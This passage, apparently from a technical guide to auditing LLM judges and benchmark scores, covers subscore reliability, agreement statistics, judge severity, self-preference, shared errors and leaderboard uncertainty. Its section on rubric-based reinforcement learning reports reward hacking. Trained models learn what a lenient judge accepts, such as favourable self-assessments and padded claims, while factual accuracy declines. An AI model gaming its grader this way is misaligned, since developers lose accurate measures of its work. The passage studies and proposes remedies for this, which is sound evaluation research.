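For the observed correlation of 0.53, a dimension needs a reliability above 0.70. If the true correlation were 0.80, the top of the confidence interval, the dimension would need 0.89.

The factuality score may well meet both standards. Han and colleagues repeated their evaluation of three systems, and the systems' factuality scores had standard deviations of 0.2, 1.0 and 2.7 points across runs. The spread between systems was 6.7 points, which suggests a reliability of about 0.94. But these runs used the same 150 tasks, and the scores would probably change more on a different set. The evidence therefore favours reporting factuality separately, but it is not conclusive.

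The calculation is rough because it treats estimates from 17 systems as exact. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) criticizes Haberman's method for ignoring this sampling error, and Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to account for it with statistical tests. The problem is far more serious for a benchmark with 17 systems than for an exam with thousands of students.

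Averaging over more tasks reduces the chance error in both the dimension scores and the total, but it doesn't make the dimensions more distinct. If factuality and overall quality are almost perfectly correlated, the total will be nearly as informative about factuality as the factuality score, however many tasks the benchmark has. Sinharay and colleagues warn against the common belief that averaging unreliable subscores over a whole institution makes them worth reporting.

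The dimension scores for a single response are much less reliable. The grid for the university query has only two rationality verdicts, far fewer than the 20 or so questions that exam subscores usually need. The factuality score may rest on dozens of claims, but these are not independent if one outdated source supplied most of them. For one response, a low dimension score is more useful as a reason to read the verdicts behind it than as a measurement of the system.

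A subscore that fails the test can still improve a prediction when combined with the total. In every subject on the teachers' exam, a weighted average of the two was more accurate (0.79 to 0.87) than either alone. Such an average is useful for predicting a student's next science score, but less suitable for debugging a search agent, because the agent's adjusted factuality score would rise when its reasoning improved, even if it made just as many false claims.

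Passing the test also doesn't prove that a score measures what its label says. A factuality score that really measured how many sources a report cited would pass if it were reliable and quite distinct from the rationality score. A distinct criterion may not affect the overall verdict, either. Conciseness was one of the more distinct criteria in Feuer and colleagues' study, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts.

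## Checking the judge against people and known errors

Checking whether a score is right, and not only reliable and distinct, requires comparing the judge's verdicts with gold labels (trusted verdicts, usually from human experts). These labels are slow to collect, but a benchmark team needs them for only a sample of its responses.

### Drawing a sample and labelling it

The sample should come from the tasks and systems the benchmark will score, because a judge that does well on one set of tasks may do badly on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ranked 21 judges on three public test sets and found that a judge's rank differed by up to 14 places from one set to another.

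A random sample may contain very few failures. If 95% of responses name a weakness for every university, only about five in a random sample of 100 will test whether the judge detects an omission. The team can add responses from weaker systems or plant errors in good ones. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built a whole test by planting errors, with 210 short answers to 15 science questions and a ten-item checklist for each question. Where an answer lacked an item, Zhu usually added a sentence on the same topic that didn't satisfy the checklist. With planted errors, the team knows the correct labels without needing annotators. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so a good sample includes both.

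For natural responses, people have to supply the labels. At least two experts should grade each criterion without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's, and the team should keep each expert's answers separately. Where the experts disagree, the judge's apparent error may be a reasonable reading of an unclear criterion.

Some teams try to avoid this work by using statistics that need no gold labels, such as KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the same responses. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Zhu's answers, its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223, compared with 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. KR-20 therefore reflects the answers and the checklists, and provides almost no information about the judge. In simulations with a fixed rate of judge error, Zhu got values from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality.

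### What 95% agreement can hide

With gold labels, the team can count two kinds of error for each criterion. A false accept is a response that the judge passes and the experts fail, and a false reject is the opposite. The table shows invented results for 100 responses to the university query.

| Criterion | Experts pass | Judge passes | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
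| Lists only universities in the 2026 top 100 | 60 | 59 | 2 of 40 | 3 of 60 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Gives a strength for every university | 94 | 89 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 94 | 95% | 0.68 |
| Names a specific weakness for every university | 94 | 99 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 94 | 95% | 0.27 |

The judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time on all three criteria, but it passes almost everything on the third and misses five of the six real failures. A developer whose system skipped weaknesses would probably never find out from this judge.

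If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On the third criterion, the experts pass 94% of responses and the judge passes 99%, so they would agree by chance on 93.1% of responses (0.94 × 0.99 + 0.06 × 0.01). Their observed agreement of 95% is barely higher. For real judges on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 33 to 41 points lower than raw agreement.

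Kappa can also be low when a judge is fairly good but nearly every response passes. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and uses two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Neither would reveal the bad criterion in the table. PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1 for yes/no verdicts, so it is 0.90 in every row, and AC1 is higher for the third criterion (0.95) than for the first (0.90). The two error rates are more useful than any of these coefficients.

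Zhu's judge was 95% accurate, but it marked 10.4% of the missing items as present and only 0.1% of the present items as missing. At these rates, an answer with five of the ten items would score about 5.5 on average, and an answer with nine would score about 9.1. This leniency raises the scores of weak answers most, which makes systems look more alike than they are.

### Rewriting the criteria that fail

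Errors often concentrate in a few criteria, which makes repairs practical. In Zhu's test, 5 of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 53,447 verdicts in which a judge passed a criterion that three stronger models all failed. They had GPT-5.4 describe each mistake. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response did not state, and in 29% it accepted the right topic instead of the precise claim. A weak judge and a strong one made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, so the criteria's wording is worth fixing even with a good judge.

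Depending on the kind of mistake the judge makes, the rubric's author can split a criterion that has several parts, require the judge to quote the passage that meets a criterion, or write the expected claim into the criterion. For example, the criterion "names a weakness specific to each university" could be extended to say that "competition is strong" doesn't count.

The team should test the new wording on fresh responses, because it may have fitted the wording to the old ones. If the judge still fails on a criterion, the team can drop it if it is optional. Dropping an essential one, such as the correct list of universities, would hide the worst failures, so a person or a lookup in the QS table should grade it instead.

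### Severity and version changes

Severity is a grader's consistent tendency to score lower or higher than a reference. It appears as an imbalance between false accepts and false rejects when verdicts are yes/no, and as a gap between the judge's average score and the experts' when scores are numerical.

An AI judge's average score can be far from the human average. On the Portuguese essays in Sunkavalli's study, scored out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 averaged 30 points above the human average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it, so the 12 judges' averages differed by up to 219 points. But their correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a correlation. On the English essays, the highest and lowest judge averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people's averages differed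 by about 1%.

New versions of a model can be just as disruptive. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that switched judges between two terms could easily mistake either shift for a change in its students' writing.

The standard remedy is to have people score a set of anchor essays and then adjust the judge's scores by the average difference. With 30 anchors, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 162, and with 100 it fell to 160. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, which a constant adjustment can't remove. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays were ones that people had passed but Nova Lite failed. Adjustment cut this to 10%, but Nova Lite then passed another 16% that people had failed, so it still got about a quarter of the decisions wrong.

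Anchors also help detect how a new version of the judge affects scores. Of the five changes Sunkavalli studied, rescoring 20 essays with both versions would catch four at least 86% of the time, but the smallest, 19 points, needs about 100 essays. Running the same judge several times can't replace this check, because it makes the score more stable but no closer to the human score.

A constant adjustment may not be enough on every test. On two of the four English essay sets, the judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones, and on another set they did the opposite. The anchors should therefore cover the whole range of quality.

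A constant difference does not change how one judge ranks systems, but it affects comparisons over time and absolute claims, such as the claim that all 17 systems in DailyReport fall below "acceptable". Han and colleagues plan to keep updating their tasks. If they also replace the judge, they will need to regrade some old responses with the new one.

### Judges that favour their own outputs

Self-preference is harder to justify when a program can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and each other's responses on two benchmarks that allow this, IFEval, which has instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems with automatic tests. For each judge, they divided the false-accept rate on its own outputs by the rate on outputs from unrelated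 models.

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two clearly so. The effect was much stronger on code, where GPT-5's ratio was 20 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8. The ratio of 20 sounds worse than it is, because GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right and probably made few false accepts on other models' code. Strong models' bugs may also be harder to find. But when the team compared only programs about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio still ranged from 7 to 15.

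No program can check HealthBench's medical criteria, so the team used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers about 11 points too high out of 100, after allowing for its general leniency, and GPT-5 scored its own between 4 and 5 points too high. The two Llama models, if anything, scored their own answers too low. Self-preference was stronger on penalties and communication criteria than on accuracy criteria.

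An audit can detect self-preference by reporting the judge's false-accept rate separately for each system that wrote responses. The simplest protection is to use a judge from a model family that isn't being ranked. A panel of five judges from different families also reduced self-preference on IFEval but didn't eliminate it.

DailyReport's judge, Gemini-3-Flash, grades three Gemini systems and may favor them because they come from its own model family. None of the three is among the top five on the user-preference score, so this self-preference can't explain which systems lead, but it could still raise the Gemini systems a few places. Han and colleagues publish a single accuracy figure for all systems together, so readers can't tell whether the judge is more lenient with Gemini systems.

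### When 1 means excellent

A judge should rate an output as equally good whether the rubric defines 5 as excellent and 1 as poor or the other way round. Kim, Kim and colleagues (*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, 2026) reversed the numbers, left the descriptions unchanged and converted the scores back, so that a reversed score of *s* on a five-point scale became 6 − *s*. They also repeated the normal grading, since a judge sometimes scores the same output differently on a second run.

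On summaries of news articles, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 97.7% of the time when it repeated the normal grading and 80.8% of the time when the scale was reversed. GPT-5.4 had a similar rate after the reversal, 81.9%, but matched its own scores only 86.2% of the time when it repeated the normal grading. Most of GPT-5.4's disagreement after the reversal was therefore ordinary inconsistency, while most of Gemma's came from the direction of the scale. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal caused extra disagreement in 34 of 35 cases, and in 30 of them the extra disagreement exceeded the two-point margin that the team allowed for noise.

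The effect was usually smallest on factual consistency with the source article and larger on coherence and relevance. A judge can check consistency against the article but has to form its own standard for coherence, which may leave more room for the numbers to influence its score. The study didn't test yes/no verdicts, so it's unclear how much the effect matters for most checklists.

Averaging scores from the original and reversed scales usually helps a little, but it requires scoring every response twice. It raised agreement with people's ratings in 13 of 14 cases and accuracy on pairs of responses in 17 of 21. Some of the gain in accuracy on pairs may come from the half-points that averaging creates, which break ties between responses. An option that requires less scoring is to reverse the scale on a small sample and choose a judge whose scores hardly change.

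### Errors that judges share

A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Real judges may be closer to the second case. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares LLM judges with decision models, which are cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. On the 84 wrong verdicts in which one classifier, Jev, was most confident, three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

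Some of these "errors" may be legitimate opinions. Where several people had labelled the cases, they disagreed with one another on most of those that Jev confidently got wrong. Even so, no panel was significantly more accurate than its best single member. Sending the classifier's least confident verdicts to an LLM judge saved money but added little accuracy.

This fits with the panel's partial success in reducing self-preference. Voting can reduce the influence of a bias specific to one judge, but it can't correct a mistake that all the judges make. Reviewing only the cases where judges disagree will miss these shared mistakes, so people should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. For factual criteria such as the list of universities, giving one judge the current QS table would probably help more than adding another judge.

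### Small changes of wording and substance

Researchers have often tested whether judges react to things that shouldn't matter, such as length and formatting, and the results are sometimes reassuring. For instance, Norman and colleagues found very little bias towards longer answers. But a judge that gave every response the same verdict would also pass these tests.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others changed the substance by making a claim cover more cases or making it more certain. Three people who didn't know which version had been edited decided whether each edit made the claim stronger.

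The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the surface edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits to substance. Extending a claim to a new field changed the verdict 44.5% of the time, while deleting a hedge such as "may" changed it only 21.0% of the time. In an answer to the university query, a judge might therefore give the same verdict to "may have weak links with industry" and "has weak links with industry", even if the source supports only the first.

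The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-off used to convert the judges' graded scores into verdicts. The team set it so that each judge stayed stable on at least 90% of surface edits. With a looser cut-off, the judges would catch more real changes but also react to more surface edits. The team also discarded the edits that added length, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits changed the meaning.

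Public sets of labels may not reveal the weakness, because a judge can agree with them partly by relying on surface features such as length. In five of these sets, a simple program that used only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for guessing between two responses. RewardBench tried to prevent an advantage for long answers, but in its set the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

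Pairs of edited responses are a better addition to an audit. For the university query, the team could swap two ranks in a correct response, which should lower the factuality score, and separately put the original list into a table, which should not change any score. The false-accept rate on the damaged versions and the false-reject rate on the reformatted ones together show whether the judge's scores depend on the content.

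### DailyReport's own validation

To check the instruction-following verdicts, Han and colleagues sampled 300 subtasks. Annotators and the judge graded them independently, and experts then looked at both results and set the final labels. The judge matched these labels 96.5% of the time, and the annotators 88.4%.

Showing the experts both answers is useful because a person can easily miss a passage in a long report that the judge found. But seeing the judge's verdict may also have influenced them, and a rough calculation shows how much the accuracies depend on their choices. Suppose the experts accepted every verdict on which the judge and the annotators agreed, and otherwise picked one of the two. They then overruled the judge on 3.5% of subtasks and the annotators on 11.6%, so the judge and the annotators disagreed on 15.1%, and the experts sided with the judge in about three-quarters of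 those cases. If they had sided with each equally often, both accuracies would have been about 92%. Under the same assumption, any mistake that the judge and the annotators shared would count as correct for both.

The 96.5% accuracy also has the same weakness as the third row of the worked table. The 17 systems average 0.966 on instruction following. Since each verdict is 0, 0.5 or 1, between 93% and 97% of the subtasks must have received full marks. A program that gave every subtask full marks would therefore agree with the judge on that same share, and if the sample was typical, its accuracy might not be far below 96.5%. Han and colleagues don't report a false-accept rate, so readers can't tell how many of the few real omissions the judge caught.

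The evidence for the other dimensions is thinner. Because people find factuality and rationality hard to annotate in long reports, the team used manual spot checks, which gave accuracies of 94.2% and 95.3%. If the checkers started from the judge's verdicts, they were probably more inclined to agree than people grading from scratch. Planted errors would suit these dimensions well because nobody would need to annotate the full report. For example, changing one figure in a verified table creates a false claim that the fact-checking system should find.

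The team used the same kind of comparison to choose its judge. Gemini-3-Flash scored 96.5% on instruction following, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 95.1% and GPT-5.2 92.1%. If the experts set the labels after seeing only Gemini's verdicts, its small lead over Claude is weak evidence that it is the better judge. The choice is still easy to defend on cost, because Gemini-3-Flash was less than a fifth of the price.

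### Training a model on rubric scores

The judge's errors matter even more when developers use its scores for training. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, a judge scores them against a rubric, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those with the highest scores. If the judge reliably accepts responses that fall short of a criterion in a particular way, the model can learn to write them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 project in which models learned to add long, favourable assessments of their own work.

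In its own experiments, the team trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. It checked the training judge against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the cheap judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical verdicts. As training went on, the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly passed criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

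The 82.9% figure didn't reflect this because it was based on responses from a model that hadn't yet learned what the judge would accept. Developers therefore have to repeat the audit with new responses during training.

A better judge can't make up for criteria the rubric leaves out. On medical questions, with the stronger training judge, the panel preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but preferred the original model's response for 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

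The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided a fault. A longer response with more claims could therefore gain points even if more of the claims were false. The experiment doesn't prove that this imbalance caused the decline. The rubric-free judges were also LLMs, so a comparison by human experts would make the result more convincing.

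Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, followed the same process on new tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the same responses every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

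To address this, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on satisfying any one of them every time. They score all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. Ignoring half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA and from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench. Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a requirement appears twice and each copy has a 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time. The team therefore also tested a version that ignores similar criteria together.

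Stopping training in time would have helped more than the remedy did. Without the remedy, the ResearchQA score peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the average late in training with it. Periodic grading by a stronger judge can reveal the peak. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those responses are under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric, and in every main run it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

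Other remedies change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Some such change is necessary when the rubric is incomplete, because randomly leaving out criteria cannot add a missing one. If no criterion deducted points for doubtful weaknesses, a model trained on the university query would still learn to pad its answer with them.

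## Reporting the scores and their uncertainty

Even if the judge is accurate, a score such as o3 Deep Research's 2.42 on DailyReport is hard to interpret on its own. Readers need to know how the team calculated it, what evidence supports it, and how much it might change with other tasks or another judge.

### What to publish with a score

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Each dimension-level score, with the number of tasks and subtasks behind it | A factuality score from 12 subtasks is far less certain than one from 1,200 |
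| The aggregation rule, including its treatment of missing scores | One reading of DailyReport's formula gives a perfect list of universities 1, and another gives it 0.5 |
| The full rubric and the version of the task set | Different criteria or tasks can change the score of an unchanged system |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and settings | A new version may be more severe |
| The tested system's version, tools and settings | The same model can do much better with another setting |
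| The verdicts and the evidence for them | A reader can check a verdict that looks wrong |
| An error margin, and what it allows for | Many published margins ignore the choice of tasks |

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's settings can affect its score. The paper tested two models on the 161 general tasks in its 300-task benchmark for AI agents, using different reasoning budgets, which limit how much a model thinks before it acts. On the low budget, GPT-5.4 passed 57.8% of the tasks in all three attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 32.3%. On the high budget, the figures were 60.2% and 55.9%. The gap between the models was 25.5 points on the low budget and 4.3 on the high one, so readers need to know the budget to interpret the gap.

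Version names matter because companies update their models without notice. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) advises researchers to record version identifiers and access dates, and to keep the judge's raw output.

### From a score back to the evidence

Claw-Eval stores the evidence for every verdict, so a reader can go from the final score to a dimension, then to a criterion, and then to the file or log entry behind it. In one published case, an agent had to find when a person operates a machine in an eight-minute video, and crop a frame to centre a passing subject, which was a dog. The agent scored 0.56, and a reader can trace the number as follows:

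1. The final score is 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness, or 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 1.
2. Completion is 0.45 because the agent got 0.25 for timing (weight 0.4), 0.5 for the crop (weight 0.5) and 1 for saving the picture (weight 0.1).
3. Timing is 0.25 because the agent's answer, 304 to 307 seconds, shares one second with the correct answer, 303 to 305 seconds, out of the four seconds that the two cover together.
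4. The saved picture shows the dog off-centre and partly cut off.

Robustness measures how well an agent recovers from tool failures that the team injects, and the robustness score is 1 if no failures are injected. The team injected none in its main runs, so every agent that broke no safety rule started with 0.2 points.

Stored evidence also helps people settle disputes. Ye and colleagues examined 27 safety and robustness problems that their full grading system had detected and a plain LLM judge had missed. Two people reviewed the records without knowing which method had flagged each case, and the final human verdict supported the full system in 25 cases.

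For DailyReport, a comparable trail would include each extracted claim, the search queries, and the passages the checker relied on. Links alone wouldn't be enough because web pages change. For example, someone who doubts a verdict on a university's rank needs to see the QS table as the checker saw it.

### Repeatability and sampling error

When Han and colleagues repeated their evaluation of three systems, the user-preference scores had standard deviations of only 0.007 to 0.010. They conclude that the benchmark gives stable results. The results are repeatable, meaning that a second evaluation on the same 150 tasks would give nearly the same averages, but these standard deviations don't measure how much the scores would change with 150 other tasks.

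The error from the choice of tasks is called sampling error. If a system's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of its average over *n* tasks is

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If the standard deviation of scores across tasks, *s*, is 0.7, the standard error with 150 tasks is 0.06, about six times the variation between repeated runs. The 95% interval for o3 Deep Research then runs from about 2.31 to 2.53, which includes the scores of Gemini Deep Research (2.41) and o4-mini Deep Research (2.40).

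The standard deviation of 0.7 is an assumption, but a smaller value wouldn't make the ranking reliable. Each task gets a whole-number level, so an average of 2.42 requires a standard deviation of at least 0.49. That minimum occurs when 58% of the responses are at level 2 and the rest are at level 3, and even then the standard error is 0.04.

*New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. When NIST tested 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is the better target for DailyReport because its tasks represent everyday requests in general.

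Many benchmarks publish only the narrower margin. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives PaperBench as one example and reanalyses another, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench's published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals separated none of the pairs.

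Counting subtasks as independent also makes a margin too narrow. Suppose 150 tasks have eight subtasks each, and scores within a task have a correlation of 0.3. The 1,200 subtasks then provide as much information as 1,200 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 387, independent ones. Scores on tasks about the same news event may also be correlated. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clusters. The bootstrap is a simpler method. It draws 150 tasks at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, recalculates every score, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin, even for a score with a complicated aggregation rule.

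### Comparing systems on the same tasks

All 17 systems in DailyReport answered the same tasks, which makes comparisons sharper than their separate margins suggest. If a task is hard for everyone, it lowers both scores and hardly affects the difference between them. For systems *A* and *B*,

$$\operatorname{Var}(A - B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A, B)$$

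The covariance is large when the two systems tend to do well on the same tasks. If both systems have a standard deviation of 0.7, the gap between them must be about 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison, which ignores the covariance. In a paired comparison, the gap must be 0.11 if the systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.07 if the correlation is 0.8. GPT-5.4 with search tools leads Claude Opus 4.6 with search tools by 0.10, so whether this lead is significant depends on a correlation that readers can't calculate from the averages. A benchmark should therefore publish each system's score on every task.

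*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. For a typical pair of models that each solve about half the problems, a paired analysis, which compares the models' scores problem by problem, reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 percentage points to 8.

A paired comparison still can't distinguish o3 from o4-mini, however. Their gap of 0.02 amounts to about three levels across 150 tasks. In the most favourable case, the two systems tied on 147 tasks and o3 was one level better on the other three. If two equally good systems differed on three tasks, one of them would do better on all three a quarter of the time. If the correlation is 0.5, a gap of 0.02 would need about 4,700 tasks to reach significance.

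A table of 17 systems contains 136 pairs. If all the systems were equally good, about seven pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level. A reader who picks out the most striking gap after seeing the table therefore needs stronger evidence than one who planned the comparison in advance.

### Smaller groups, larger errors

Han and colleagues also break down the user-preference scores by ten domains and two task types. The 20 cells average 7.5 tasks each, with about ten in each fact-collecting cell and five in each analytical cell. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error is 0.22 for ten tasks and 0.31 for five. Two equally good systems could therefore differ by half a level in an analytical cell. The 17 systems have 340 such scores in total, so some will look unusually high or low by chance.

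Averaging over all the systems reduces the uncertainty in a domain's score less than it seems to, because the systems all answered the same few tasks. Han and colleagues found that scores were generally higher in politics and law than in sports and entertainment, and suggest that official sources make politics and law easier to check. That is plausible, but a few unusually hard sports tasks would have the same effect. If each domain has 15 tasks and the systems' scores have a correlation of 0.5, two domain averages need to differ by about 0.36 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

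The team would need 3,000 tasks to make every cell as precise as the overall score. It can more easily merge cells, or report the number of tasks in each cell and present the breakdown as a source of ideas to test.

### What more tasks, judges and repeats can fix

Generalizability theory, which educational and psychological researchers have long used to study human raters, covers the other sources of variation in scores. Researchers use a pilot study to estimate how much of the variance comes from tasks, judges, prompts and repeated calls. They then use a formula to predict how much error would remain if they added more of each.

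Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give a version for *n* tasks, *m* responses per task and *K* judges from a panel of *J*:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{nmK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{J-K}{J-1}$$

Adding tasks reduces every source of uncertainty in the score except differences in judges' severity, which only more judges can reduce. If the added responses are to the same tasks, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks also stays the same.

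The table shows the formula applied to GPT-5.2's score on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, where five LLM judges gave scores from 1 to 10. The estimated variances were 0.634 for tasks, 0.076 for responses, 0.339 for judges and 0.564 for all remaining variation.

| Design | Judge calls | Standard error for this judge or panel | Standard error including the choice of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions, one response each, one judge | 80 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
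| 80 questions, ten responses each, one judge | 800 | 0.09 | 0.59 |
| 800 questions, one response each, one judge | 800 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 80 questions, one response each, all five judges | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80 questions, one response each, judges take turns | 80 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

With the same 800 calls, using ten times as many questions leaves less than half the error of collecting ten responses per question. The 0.09 is probably too optimistic, because the "rest" includes a judge's peculiar opinions about particular questions, which repeats don't remove.

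Splitting the 80 questions evenly among the five judges is an easy improvement. Each judge grades 16 questions, and their differences in severity cancel out without extra judge calls. In simulated evaluations with five judge calls per question, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's 51% of the time with a single judge and 20% of the time with the questions split. The comparison treats the panel's average as correct, so it doesn't account for mistakes that all five judges share.

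The biggest source of error varies between benchmarks, so a pilot is worth running to identify it. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that 73% of the variance came from judges and their interactions with items and prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored without a judge, about 80% came from differences between questions. Asking each MMLU question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget mostly for new questions.

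More data can make a margin of error misleading. Messing had LLMs judge pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and calculated 95% intervals from one judge with one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the average across all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the results from one judge and one prompt.

Varying the prompt can also raise reliability, as Kishore illustrates with simulated essay-style ratings. If we ignore differences in severity, one call has a reliability of 0.74, and five calls with the same model and prompt raise it only to 0.78. Four calls that combine two models with two prompts raise it to 0.88. Kishore chose the variances, so the example shows the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real judges.

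Repeats are more useful when the tested system writes a new response each time and the comparison is paired. Pairing removes much of the variation between tasks, so random variation between responses to the same task can become the main source of error. On HumanEval, averaging several responses per problem cuts the smallest difference Wang can detect from 8 points to between 2 and 4. Regrading a single response would not produce this gain. Wang's evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain may differ for rubric scores.

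### How much of a leaderboard's order is noise

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured these errors on MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. Four judges graded the same responses from ten models ten times. Ayyagari fixed each judge's version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero.

The verdicts still changed between runs. On the two benchmarks where judges compare pairs of responses, the chance that two runs disagreed on a verdict ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval. It was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, where 12.5% of the verdicts changed at least once. Two runs disagreed on those verdicts about 40% of the time.

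These changes largely cancelled out in the averages. Gemini put the same models in its top one, three and five every time, but the order of many neighbouring models was uncertain. Ayyagari used a paired bootstrap to count how many of the nine neighbouring pairs on each Arena-Hard leaderboard the data couldn't separate. The bootstrap varied only the prompts, then only the judge's runs, then both.

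| Judge | Only prompts vary | Only runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

A perfectly consistent judge would therefore leave most of these pairs unresolved. The exact counts depend on how similar the ten models are. The four judges compared responses instead of applying a rubric. They all ran on one Google cloud platform, so the amount of randomness may differ on other platforms.

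Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders, although a length limit that cut off some responses may have contributed. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held for every judge.

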